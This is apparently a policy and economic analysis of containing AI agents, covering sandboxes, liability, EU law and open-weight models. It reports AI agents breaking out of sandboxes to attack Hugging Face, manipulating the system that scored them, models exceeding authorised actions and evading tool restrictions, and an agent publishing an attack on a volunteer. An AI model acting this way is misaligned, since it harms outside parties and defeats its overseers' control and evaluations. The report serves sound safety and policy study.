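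OpenAI says that agents used a publicly known kernel flaw on 19 July to gain more control over its research systems, but that this did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Patching the flaw promptly would therefore have protected OpenAI but not Hugging Face. The agents got out through flaws in the package service that its maker, JFrog, did not know about, so no patch existed.

### The case for growing capability

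OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but it still failed. The company repaired the package service and restarted the tests, but about a day later agents reached the internet again through different flaws. This is the best evidence that a seemingly adequate boundary can fail against a capable agent that keeps looking for a way through.

Discussing the incident with Axios, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, said that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. Cotra spent six days at OpenAI investigating it with Hjalmar Wijk, also of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that the agents, after getting the answers, had kept working together to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

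Their investigation has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the evidence about earlier warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The team had more than 70,000 messages and files to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Cotra doesn't believe the agent deceived them but says there is no way to confirm this.

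Her forecast that more capable agents will try their hardest to find holes also depends on their having the same motivations as these agents did. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training can change those motivations. The company further trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the original model misbehaved less. Another model simulated all the tool calls, so the experiment shows what the model tended to attempt, not whether it could defeat real defences. The result still suggests that escapes depend on what a model has learned to pursue as well as on its skill.

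Both companies now accept part of this explanation. Anthropic at first called its July incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A month later, it still blamed its security but also cited two faults in the models: they seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers the Hugging Face incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

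### Which incidents fit which reading

| Incident | Limit that should have held | What happened to it | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Separation of the agent from live data | Missing | Poor engineering |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Sandbox without internet access | Breached, repaired and breached again | Both |
| Anthropic's four security tests | Sandbox without internet access | Misconfigured | Poor engineering, made worse by the models' behaviour |
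| AISI's test | Rules about authorised actions | The model exceeded them | The model's behaviour |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Network restrictions | Breached | Unclear, though recent hardening had not prevented it |
| Anthropic's October cases | Instructions and restrictions in tools and websites | Models ignored or got around them | Mostly the models' behaviour |

Only the OpenAI breaches clearly involve agents defeating a network boundary that was in place, and they don't show that every such boundary will fail. The agents escaped through a service that OpenAI had left reachable because their work required it, much as data left Cowork through a domain that the product needed. A sandbox with no such service would have withstood those particular flaws, but the agents could then have used only packages installed in advance, which would have made some tasks slower or impossible.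 The two readings therefore differ partly over how much usefulness a developer should give up for protection. As agents become more capable, each convenient exception becomes riskier, and the same protection requires giving up more usefulness.

The earlier calculation of expected loss assumed that a containment layer is no more likely to break when the model misbehaves. The breaches also undermine that assumption, because at OpenAI the agents that misbehaved most persistently were the ones attacking the boundary. This is a reason to use several independent layers, as OpenAI now does.

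### What tests without safeguards show about products

The laboratory tests differed from commercial use in ways that made trouble more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. Many tasks may also have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

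OpenAI later tested how much its product safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, running the model in a production harness with the usual instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found in July. Both companies are assessing their own products after the fact, so outside tests would be valuable. If their claims are correct, they mostly support model-side safety.

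The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but customers can't use that rate to estimate how often a commercial agent will do something similar. The testers told models to attack computers, an instruction most customers never give, and the first review missed some of the records.

The tests show what capable models may do when something blocks their work. Commercial agents also meet broken tools, missing files and tasks they can't complete, though they usually have less time to look for a way around them. The finding is most relevant to an agent that works unattended for hours with a shell and wide access, and less relevant to an assistant that can only search an inbox and pay listed suppliers.

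Product safeguards also do not cover every kind of loss. PocketOS, for example, lost its data while using a commercial product. A classifier designed to detect cyberattacks may not flag a command to delete a database, because administrators issue such commands legitimately.

Customers may also have more trouble noticing a failure than developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic keep detailed records of their tests and employ security teams, yet they took weeks or months to find some of the incidents. The invoice firm would probably learn about a misdirected payment when the real supplier asked why it hadn't been paid.

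## Why developers build open-ended agents, and what could change that

OpenAI strengthened its sandbox after its agents had attacked another company, and accepted slower research as one of the drawbacks. A company that sells agents has an extra reason to hesitate before containing them, because customers who find a contained agent frustrating can switch to a rival's. People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether competition must favour the less restricted system.

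### The argument that agents outcompete tools

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* distinguishes tool AIs, which only supply information and leave people to decide what to do with it, from agent AIs, which act on their own. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern gives two reasons to think that tools would lose to agents, even though keeping AI systems as tools might seem to offer their benefits without the dangers of autonomy.

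One reason developers build open-ended agents is economic. People want results more than advice, just as a driver would rather arrive than have directions. People also slow a system down. If human checks take up half the time of each trading decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of the process. As the software improves, people can also become the main source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, Gwern reports that from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

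Developers also build open-ended agents because freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, consult outside sources and spend longer on harder questions. Gwern also argues that an agent can match any tool, because it can always limit itself to giving answers, and can do better whenever acting helps. This assumes that the agent can learn when acting doesn't help.

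A contained agent acts by itself within limits that software enforces, so it is not a tool in Gwern's sense. The argument that humans are too slow therefore counts against approval requests but not against a sandbox or a rule-based gate. It can even support enforced limits. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted after its software went wrong, and says no profitable firm of this kind can afford to have many people checking its trades. An automatic cap on trading can still limit the loss when people are too slow to step in.

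The logical objection to containment is stronger. An unrestricted agent can do everything a contained one can, so its best available result is never worse. But real agents don't always choose the best action, and attackers can exploit the extra actions. One design that kept raw emails and web pages away from the main agent completed slightly more benchmark tasks than the undefended agent.

Gwern also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure towards them to persist.

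### Drexler's open agency model

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes to get difficult work done without a single agent that both makes the plans and carries them out. He divides the work into roles:

1. Models propose several plans in response to a stated goal.
2. Other models compare and criticise the plans, which helps people to choose one.
3. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets.
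4. Independent monitors evaluate the results, and people revise the plan.

At the invoice firm, one model could propose the week's payments and a second could compare them with the firm's orders. A third component could then make the payments the owner chose, up to the weekly cap. Drexler gives the everyday example of travel planning, where an AI system suggests options and only needs to act when it makes the reservations.

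Drexler stresses that dividing the work does not require weaker models, since a very capable model could fill any of the roles. This answers part of Gwern's case, because the planning model can still think for as long as necessary and consult any source its role allows, though it cannot act directly on its conclusions. Drexler accepts that single agents may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving or playing a board game. His approach is meant for long projects that already involve many specialists, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

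Readers of Drexler's post objected that such an arrangement might be too slow or expensive to be competitive, and that its parts might compete for larger budgets. One commenter who defended it guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware to run. Experiments with simpler designs of this kind have found overheads both far below and somewhat above that range. The same commenter thought it would suit any user who has to answer for the harm an AI system causes. On that view, the market for bounded systems depends on how many such users there are.

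Drexler's agency, which divides work among separate roles, becomes a containment layer only when ordinary software enforces each part's budget and access. Without that enforcement, a model acting as critic or a budget written in a prompt provides only model-side safety, which depends on how the models behave.

### How companies sell agents

Some products fit Gwern's prediction closely. The company Stakpak advertises an agent that runs software systems around the clock and "only pings when it needs a human", according to the website of its founder, George Fahmy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, claims that laboratories make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The security company Sophos calls CaMeL and a related design promising but reports that no mainstream harness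 had adopted either when it wrote.

Other systems look more like Drexler's. In *We Gave an Agent Production Code Access* (2026), Moritz Johner of the payments company Form3 describes PatchPilot, an agent that repairs security flaws in thousands of code repositories. Conventional software sets the order of the work, and the agent only makes the repairs. It has restricted network access and makes small changes, which a person reviews. Most of the development teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also set the order of tasks in advance.

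Many popular products combine the two approaches. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes agents like Codex that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with limits on network access and computing resources. It contrasts them with Claude Code, which lets users choose how much to approve. Customers can therefore buy an agent that acts by itself within limits, which doesn't quite fit Gwern's description of either a tool or an agent.

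Part of the difference may come from who is harmed when an agent fails. Form3 would suffer directly if PatchPilot damaged its code, so it has good reason to accept a slower agent. A company that sells an agent to thousands of customers gains from every sale but may pay for only a small part of the damage the agent causes.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms sell similar agents, and each must decide whether to contain its agent or leave it open. If only one firm leaves its agent open, it takes 3 units of sales from the other because customers find the open agent more useful. Each open agent also causes 1 unit of expected harm to the firm that sells it, such as refunds and repairs, and 5 units to outsiders.

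Outsiders are people who neither make nor sell the agent. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an agent using OpenClaw published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The volunteer had no say in the agent's configuration.

The table compares each outcome with the one in which both firms contain their agents.

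| Firm A's agent | Firm B's agent | Result for A | Result for B | Result for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | Contained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | Contained | +2 | −3 | −5 |
| Contained | Open | −3 | +2 | −5 |
| Open | Open | −1 | −1 | −10 |

If B contains its agent, A gets 2 by leaving its own open and 0 by containing it. If B leaves its agent open, A loses 1 by doing the same and 3 by containing its own. A is therefore better off by 2 with an open agent whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both firms leave their agents open, and outsiders lose 10. Neither firm wins sales from the other, so each ends up 1 unit worse off than if both had contained their agents.

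Now suppose each firm has to pay *s* of the 5 units of harm that its agent causes to outsiders. An open agent still brings 3 more in sales than a contained one, but its cost to the firm rises from 1 to 1 + *s*. The firm prefers containment when

1 + *s* > 3

so the choice flips once *s* exceeds 2, or 40% of the harm to outsiders. If *s* is 3, for example, leaving the agent open makes a firm 1 unit worse off whatever its rival does. The firms then contain their agents without having to trust each other.

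A firm would also choose containment on its own if an open agent brought in less than 1 unit of extra sales. Better engineering can therefore have the same effect as liability. Claude Code's sandbox greatly reduced approval requests, which shows that a limit can make an agent more attractive to some customers.

### What the example leaves out

The example includes sales but not what customers gain from a more useful agent. Each open agent does 6 units of harm in total, including the firm's own loss. If it gave customers more than 6 units of extra value, a rule that made both firms contain their agents would leave society worse off.

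It also assumes that a firm can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the 5 units of expected harm come from a 1% chance of a disaster costing 500. A firm with 150 in assets can pay at most that amount, so its expected payment is 1.5, and it leaves its agent open even if the law makes it liable for all the harm. Firms with fewer assets would therefore have less reason to contain their agents.

Liability can also become too diluted to matter when several companies share it. An agent's failure may involve the company that made the model, the company that built the harness and the business that used the agent. If a court split the 5 units equally among them, each would pay about 1.67, below the threshold of 2. The harness maker is usually in the best position to add a containment layer, but it would still leave the agent open unless its contracts shifted some of the other companies' shares to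 it.

Real firms also interact repeatedly and can build reputations. One firm's incident may frighten customers away from the whole industry, which would give firms a reason to agree on common limits. And containment is a matter of degree, so a firm could adopt the limits that customers barely notice and leave out the rest.

This account also leaves out that customers suffer some of the harm themselves. If the invoice assistant sends £1,840 to a thief, the invoice firm loses the money. It should be willing to pay more for an agent that prevents this, but only if it can tell which agents do.

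### Why buyers can't judge a sandbox

A buyer learns little from the word "sandbox". Fahmy notes in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* that one team uses it for a container, which isolates a program but shares the computer's operating system, while another uses it for a small virtual machine. A third may only have made a folder read-only.

CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the security company's attacking agents has escaped its sandbox, which has seven layers of control. The claim may be true, but a supplier's own tests don't prove that a sandbox is secure, because customers can't tell how thorough the attacks were or whether a different attacker would have succeeded.

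In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens says OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the July incidents are plausible, but he thinks the public can't fully verify them. A company may understandably keep the details of its sandbox secret because attackers could study them, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding flaws. Mickens sees ensuring that suppliers use existing protective mechanisms as a central difficulty.

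This uncertainty can drive good products off the market. Suppose a strong sandbox costs a supplier 1.5 units per customer and reduces the customer's expected loss by 2. If only half the suppliers who advertise a strong sandbox have one, the advertisement is worth 1 to a customer, so customers won't pay the 1.5 an honest supplier needs to cover its costs. Honest suppliers then stop building strong sandboxes, and the advertisement becomes worth even less. With a reliable label, customers could pay, say, 1.75, and both sides would gain.

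### A scale for scoring sandboxes

Fahmy's taxonomy, published in March 2026, is an attempt at such a label. It scores seven layers of protection separately: isolation from the host computer, limits on computing resources, access to files, access to the network, protection of passwords, control over actions, and records of what the agent did. Each layer gets a score for how finely the owner can adjust it and another for strength, on this scale:

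| Strength | How the limit works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces it | No limit on memory |
| 1 | The agent can ignore it or go around it | A network setting that programs may choose to follow |
| 2 | Software enforces it, and an operator can change it | A proxy that handles all network traffic |
| 3 | The core of the operating system enforces it, and nobody can lift it once it is in place | A Linux restriction on the files a program may open |
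| 4 | The protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox | A sandbox with no network device |

The taxonomy also sets thresholds for particular threats. For example, it counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and password layers all score at least 2. In Fahmy's published scores, a product can be strong in one layer and still miss this threshold. In the table, E2B is a cloud sandbox service, and Warden and nono are products that a customer can add to another sandbox.

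| Product | Files | Network | Passwords | Meets the threshold for data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 2 | 1 | No |
| E2B with Warden | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Claude Code with nono | 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

E2B runs agents in a type of virtual machine that earns the top score for isolation, but an agent inside the machine can read the passwords stored there. A buyer who asked only whether E2B had a strong sandbox would miss this weakness.

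The scores for combinations are probably too high. Fahmy takes the higher of the two products' scores in each layer, which assumes the stronger product covers every route the agent could use. The scores also reflect a product's available features, some of which a customer may have switched off or never switched on.

A high score doesn't rule out flaws either. Virtual machines score 4 for isolation, yet researchers got Claude out of the one in Claude Cowork. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) instead compares sandbox software by its exposure to attack, its past flaws and the speed of its repairs. These properties affect how many flaws an attacker could find and reach. The study distinguishes them from the agent's skill, which other tests measure by checking whether agents can escape a flawed sandbox.

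Fahmy also has a commercial interest. His GitHub profile (kajogo777) lists him as the founder of Stakpak, which makes Warden. But he gives its competitor nono higher strength scores in several layers, and he invites corrections.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains the taxonomy and recommends it, but its author runs Coder, a company in this market. He notes that nearly all the scores come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests. He also points out that the taxonomy has no layer for responses after containment fails, such as shutting the system down automatically or replacing stolen passwords, and that it scores whether a system keeps records but not how soon a warning reaches a person.

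He then tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, using only public statements. He estimated a 2 for the network and 0 or 1 for passwords. He could not complete the score because he found only the phrase "highly isolated" about isolation and nothing about files or computing resources. His broader argument, that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome, is less certain because the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

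Independent testing would make scores more reliable. Under *AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for agents, an assessor can run the exact version on sale with simulated systems and attacks that are new to the agent. The test can lower a rating that the results don't support or raise one that a code inspection set too low. The scheme also requires that someone other than the developer be able to run the agent. A test of the sandbox still supports only a claim about isolation. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that other safety claims need additional evidence.

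### Commercial pressures towards containment

Unattended work is the pressure that best fits what customers already want. An agent that sorts invoices at 3 a.m. can't ask its owner, who is asleep, to approve each step, so its supplier needs some automatic protection. Gwern argues that people slow agents down, and that delay creates demand for a substitute for human checks. But the substitute doesn't have to be an enforced limit. Anthropic put Cowork's cloud sessions in a sandbox, but made a classifier the default in Claude Code.

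Large customers can also demand protection before they buy. A bank could require a supplier to meet a minimum score in each layer of the taxonomy and have an independent tester confirm it. The five-person firm lacks that bargaining power but would benefit if the supplier sold everyone the same product. Evidence that buyers are exerting this pressure is weak. Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* reports that 40% of respondents to the company's own survey named security as the top challenge in expanding their use of agents. Docker sells sandboxes, and the respondents who named security may not have refused to buy an agent because of it.

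Insurance could help where a firm is too small to pay for a disaster. In the earlier case, a firm with assets of 150 ignored most of a possible loss of 500. If the law required it to carry full insurance, an insurer would have to charge about 5 units a year for an open agent, assuming the expected harm is for one year. The premium for a contained agent would be much lower, so the firm would choose containment. But this only works if the insurer can tell which agents are contained. If it can't, it will charge every firm a similar premium, and firms won't save money by containing their agents.

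Liability has the same weakness when nobody can establish what went wrong, which can happen when an agent misuses a connected account. Requiring agents to keep records that their suppliers can't alter would make liability more effective, although records alone don't prevent harm.

### What EU law requires

Gardhouse and Oueslati call the EU AI Act the most comprehensive AI regulation to date, so it is a useful test of whether existing law compels developers to contain their agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, although agents are not a separate category. The table summarizes the most relevant provisions.

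| Provision | Who must comply | Position on containment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | Providers and users of any AI system | Names no containment measure, though compliance may need safeguards in the design |
| Transparency rules, from August 2026 | Providers of agents that deal with people or generate content | Silent |
| Rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly their providers | Require security and human oversight, but leave the method open |
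| Code of practice on safety and security | Providers of the most advanced models that choose to sign | Asks for sandboxes around the developer's models |

The strictest requirements for agents apply only to high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines from May 2026, which say that whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The listed areas include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. An agent that decides applications for welfare benefits would probably qualify, but the invoice assistant and an ordinary coding agent probably would not, however much damage they could do. Under the draft, suppliers also could not avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk task among several agents, because regulators would assess the combined system.

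The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the security requirements for agents that do qualify as high-risk. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use or outputs, and their protection must suit the risks. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but it doesn't mention sandboxes, egress control or limits on an agent's access. A supplier could therefore try to comply by using only a well-trained model and a classifier, though a regulator might decide that these were not enough.

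Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the article for not explicitly listing prompt injection among the attacks it covers, but one listed item, inputs designed to make a model err, seems broad enough to include it. Their objection to the rules on human oversight is harder to answer. The Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but by the time someone uses it, an agent may already have sent an irreversible payment. Limiting payments in advance would do more than a stop button, yet the rules treat oversight mainly as a matter of human attention.

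The code of practice addresses containment more directly. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it asks developers to sandbox models to reduce the risk that a model will copy itself elsewhere. These sandboxes protect the developer's own systems and the public, but they do not limit what a customer's agent can do with an email account. The introduction to the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says that the code covers models, not the AI systems people build with them, although developers should consider how others are likely to use their models. Signing is voluntary, and the people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the obligations it addresses.

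EU law therefore requires some high-risk agents to be secure and encourages a few developers to contain their models, but it does not explicitly require containment for the ordinary agents that firms use. The law's effect on developers also depends on enforcement. In the two-firm example, a fine changes the choice only if its expected cost exceeds 2, so if a regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must be more than 20. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU gained the power to demand access to advanced models on 2 August 2026, when the unit that evaluates them had 36 people. Those who led the drafting of the code had urged the Commission to build a safety unit of 100.

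The Commission has begun to use its powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what each company had changed. An open letter to EU leaders asked for further measures, including independent checks of developers' claims about their models.

Technical standards may influence product design sooner than new legislation. European standards bodies are preparing detailed guidance on how to meet the high-risk rules, and Gardhouse and Oueslati want it to address agents explicitly. The guidance could name least privilege and egress control as expected measures, which would give buyers and insurers something specific to check. But the high-risk rules would not cover most general-purpose assistants. Their suppliers would adopt the same measures only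 if customers demanded them or if building one version for everyone cost less than building two.

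## Is it too late? The genie argument and earlier platforms

Liability and technical standards mainly affect agents that companies have not built yet. Some people think the genie is out of the bottle, meaning that it is too late to set limits because capable models and unrestricted agents have spread too widely to recall.

Schneier makes this argument in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, he concluded that all attempts at control are "futile", including restricting models to selected users, export controls, compulsory kill switches and pauses in research. His list doesn't include a sandbox or gate that a firm puts around its own agent. Governments and developers would have to impose the measures he lists on people who may not want them, whereas the invoice firm would choose its own containment layer.

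### Four claims about the genie

The phrase covers at least four claims, which have different consequences for retrofits:

- Nobody can unlearn how to build capable agents.
- Nobody can recall a model's weights after releasing them.
- Users will not give up agents with broad access.
- Someone will always run agents without limits.

To support the claim about knowledge, Schneier says that Aisle, a Czech company, reproduced the results of Anthropic's Mythos model in finding software flaws, using a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. The general claim is almost certainly true, since a basic harness takes only a few dozen lines of code. It implies that nobody can stop new agents from appearing, but limits could still work on the agents people already use. Knowledge of how to contain agents also spreads easily, and Anthropic has given away the code for Claude Code's sandbox.

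Trend Micro, a security company, makes the claim about users in an analysis of OpenClaw: "We aren't going back to dumb chatbots." The demand for such agents is real, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw's rapid adoption. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, points out that installing such an agent used to take technical skill, which held adoption back. Many of the obstacles to installation have since gone.

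But rapid adoption shows only that people want what these agents can do, not that they object to every limit. Trend Micro itself recommends containment, though security companies sell that kind of product. If users insist on broad agents, they will reject retrofits that narrow what an agent can do, such as requiring a fixed plan when they want it to "handle my email". They may still accept a sandbox that they rarely notice, as Claude Cowork's users do.

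Schneier also claims that someone will always run agents without limits. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offers its Kimi K3 model free to anyone, and he writes that "nothing can stop you" from using it for a cyberattack.

How much this weakens the case for retrofits depends on the harm. If nine in ten firms add a supplier list to their invoice assistants, a thief who emails all of them can redirect payments only at the firms without one, so each firm that adds a list prevents some thefts. But a single uncontained agent may be enough to break into a hospital's network, and containing nine agents in ten does little to prevent that because the attacker will use one that isn't contained. Retrofits can protect people from mistakes and hijacking in agents whose owners want them contained, but not from an agent whose operator intends harm.

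### How far released models lag behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that when developers release a model's weights, the options to monitor its use, ban a customer, improve its safeguards or withdraw it are "lost permanently". Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards the model came with.

Open-weight models, whose weights are public, have been less capable than the best closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service. Several organisations have estimated how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. One of them, Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single index of capability.

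| Source | Published | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has widened. AISI's own measurements suggest it had narrowed, from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

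AISI's result depends on the kind of task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. The second comparison uses fewer tests, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence.

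Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported early excitement over GLM-5.2's ability to match the agentic capabilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the leading American models.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, uncontained copies will gain each capability about half a year after the closed models that run behind their suppliers' safeguards. This isn't certain, because AISI saw an unusually large jump in closed models' cyberattack skills in April 2026 and says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat it. GLM-5.3, released in August, had not clearly done so. Epoch AI estimates that it is level with closed models from early 2026, before the jump. Z.ai's own figures, which nobody has independently verified, show it slightly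 ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into working attacks.

The cost of running these models will not hold attackers back for long. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model needs at least 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has, but an attacker can rent a suitable computer. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

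### Containing an open-weight model

A retrofit doesn't require recalling the weights, because the containment layer sits outside them. A firm that runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers can put it in a sandbox with egress control, as it could with any other program. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that such a firm has to manage access controls, records and monitoring itself. That is more work than buying a hosted agent, but it gives the firm control over every part of the system.

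The firm would have good reason to do this work, because the model's own safeguards may offer little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or risky biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. These tests measured whether the models would obey a user's harmful requests, so they don't show how easily hidden instructions in a stranger's email could hijack either model.

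Open weights have one advantage for containment. AISI points out that a supplier can't change or withdraw a model that a firm has downloaded. A firm that has adjusted its rules to one model therefore doesn't have to adjust them again until it chooses to switch.

### What suppliers can still change

Most of the agents in this report run on hosted models, whose suppliers have far more control. A supplier can change a default, update the software around the model, restrict who may use the model or switch it off. Anthropic changed defaults and updated the surrounding software in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and the changes reached users who would never have configured a sandbox themselves.

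Developers competing for customers also held back models in 2026, so competition does not force them to release every model as soon as they can. Anthropic offered Mythos, a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it had vetted. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and paused further training of a model after one of its agents reached an outside chatbot.

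Even Z.ai, which develops open-weight models, delayed a release. It announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen its safeguards, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

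The delay gave Z.ai time to prepare, but the company lost most of its control when it published the weights on 28 August. Z.ai planned to offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users, and critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can alter the model. Z.ai keeps some influence through its licence. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, companies that offer the model as a service must undergo a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a certain amount. This requirement may influence large hosting companies that want to stay within the law, but not criminals with private copies.

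The evidence from closed models has limits too. None of these decisions took away an agent that customers depended on, which is much harder than withholding a model they have never used. The closest case is Anthropic's removal of the option to run new Cowork tasks only on the user's own computer, but those users got a replacement that could do most of the same work. The pauses also gained only limited time. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 didn't stop work on the Astra line. In each case, the developer decided when to hold back and when to resume.

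These decisions do show that suppliers can act when they want to. For an agent on a hosted model, "too late" usually means that the supplier could make the change but would lose sales or annoy its customers.

### Protection at the receiving end

An agent without any limits of its own still has to act through other people's systems. A bank, cloud provider or code-hosting service can limit what every account may do. These limits apply even if the service can't tell which model an agent runs on, or whether an agent is using the account at all.

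Suppose the invoice firm's bank holds every first payment to a new account for 24 hours and texts the owner. If the firm pays five suppliers a week and takes on one new supplier a month, the hold delays about one payment in 20. A thief needs a new account to redirect a payment, so the hold applies to every attempt. Honest payments trigger only about one text a month, few enough for the owner to read.

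The same approach would have helped PocketOS, the firm whose coding agent deleted its database. If the cloud provider had kept deleted data for a few days, the firm could have restored the database.

This kind of protection covers agents that no supplier controls, including OpenClaw and modified copies of open-weight models. But it has gaps too. A service sees only the actions that reach it, so a bank can't tell whether a known vendor delivered the goods. Small sites, like the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, may lack the staff to protect themselves. Holds and confirmations also slow down human customers, so a bank that fears losing them has much the same reason to avoid limits as a company that sells agents.

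An attacker's agent may try to break into a service instead of using it normally. The service then needs ordinary security, which may have to work faster than before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

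AISI regards the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. This works only if defenders can get access to the closed models. Schneier reports in Foreign Policy that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models to analyse the attack on its systems, because both companies restrict the models' cybersecurity abilities. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Restricting a model can therefore leave the targets of attacks less protected, unless the supplier gives defenders early access.

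### How Chrome separated websites

Engineers have added containment to widely used software before. Web browsers are a good comparison for agents because they also handle content from strangers while holding their users' passwords and private data.

Around 2009, many browser makers moved web content into low-privilege sandboxes, which made it harder for a malicious page to install software on the computer. But pages from different websites could still share a process (a running program with its own memory). An attacker who exploited a flaw in the browser could read data from another site in the same process, such as the user's bank.

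Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe how Google closed this gap in its Chrome browser:

1. Chrome gives each website a process of its own. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, the two run in separate processes.
2. A privileged part of the browser passes permitted messages between them.
3. The same part of the browser checks requests for sensitive data, such as saved passwords, and releases the data only to the site it belongs to.

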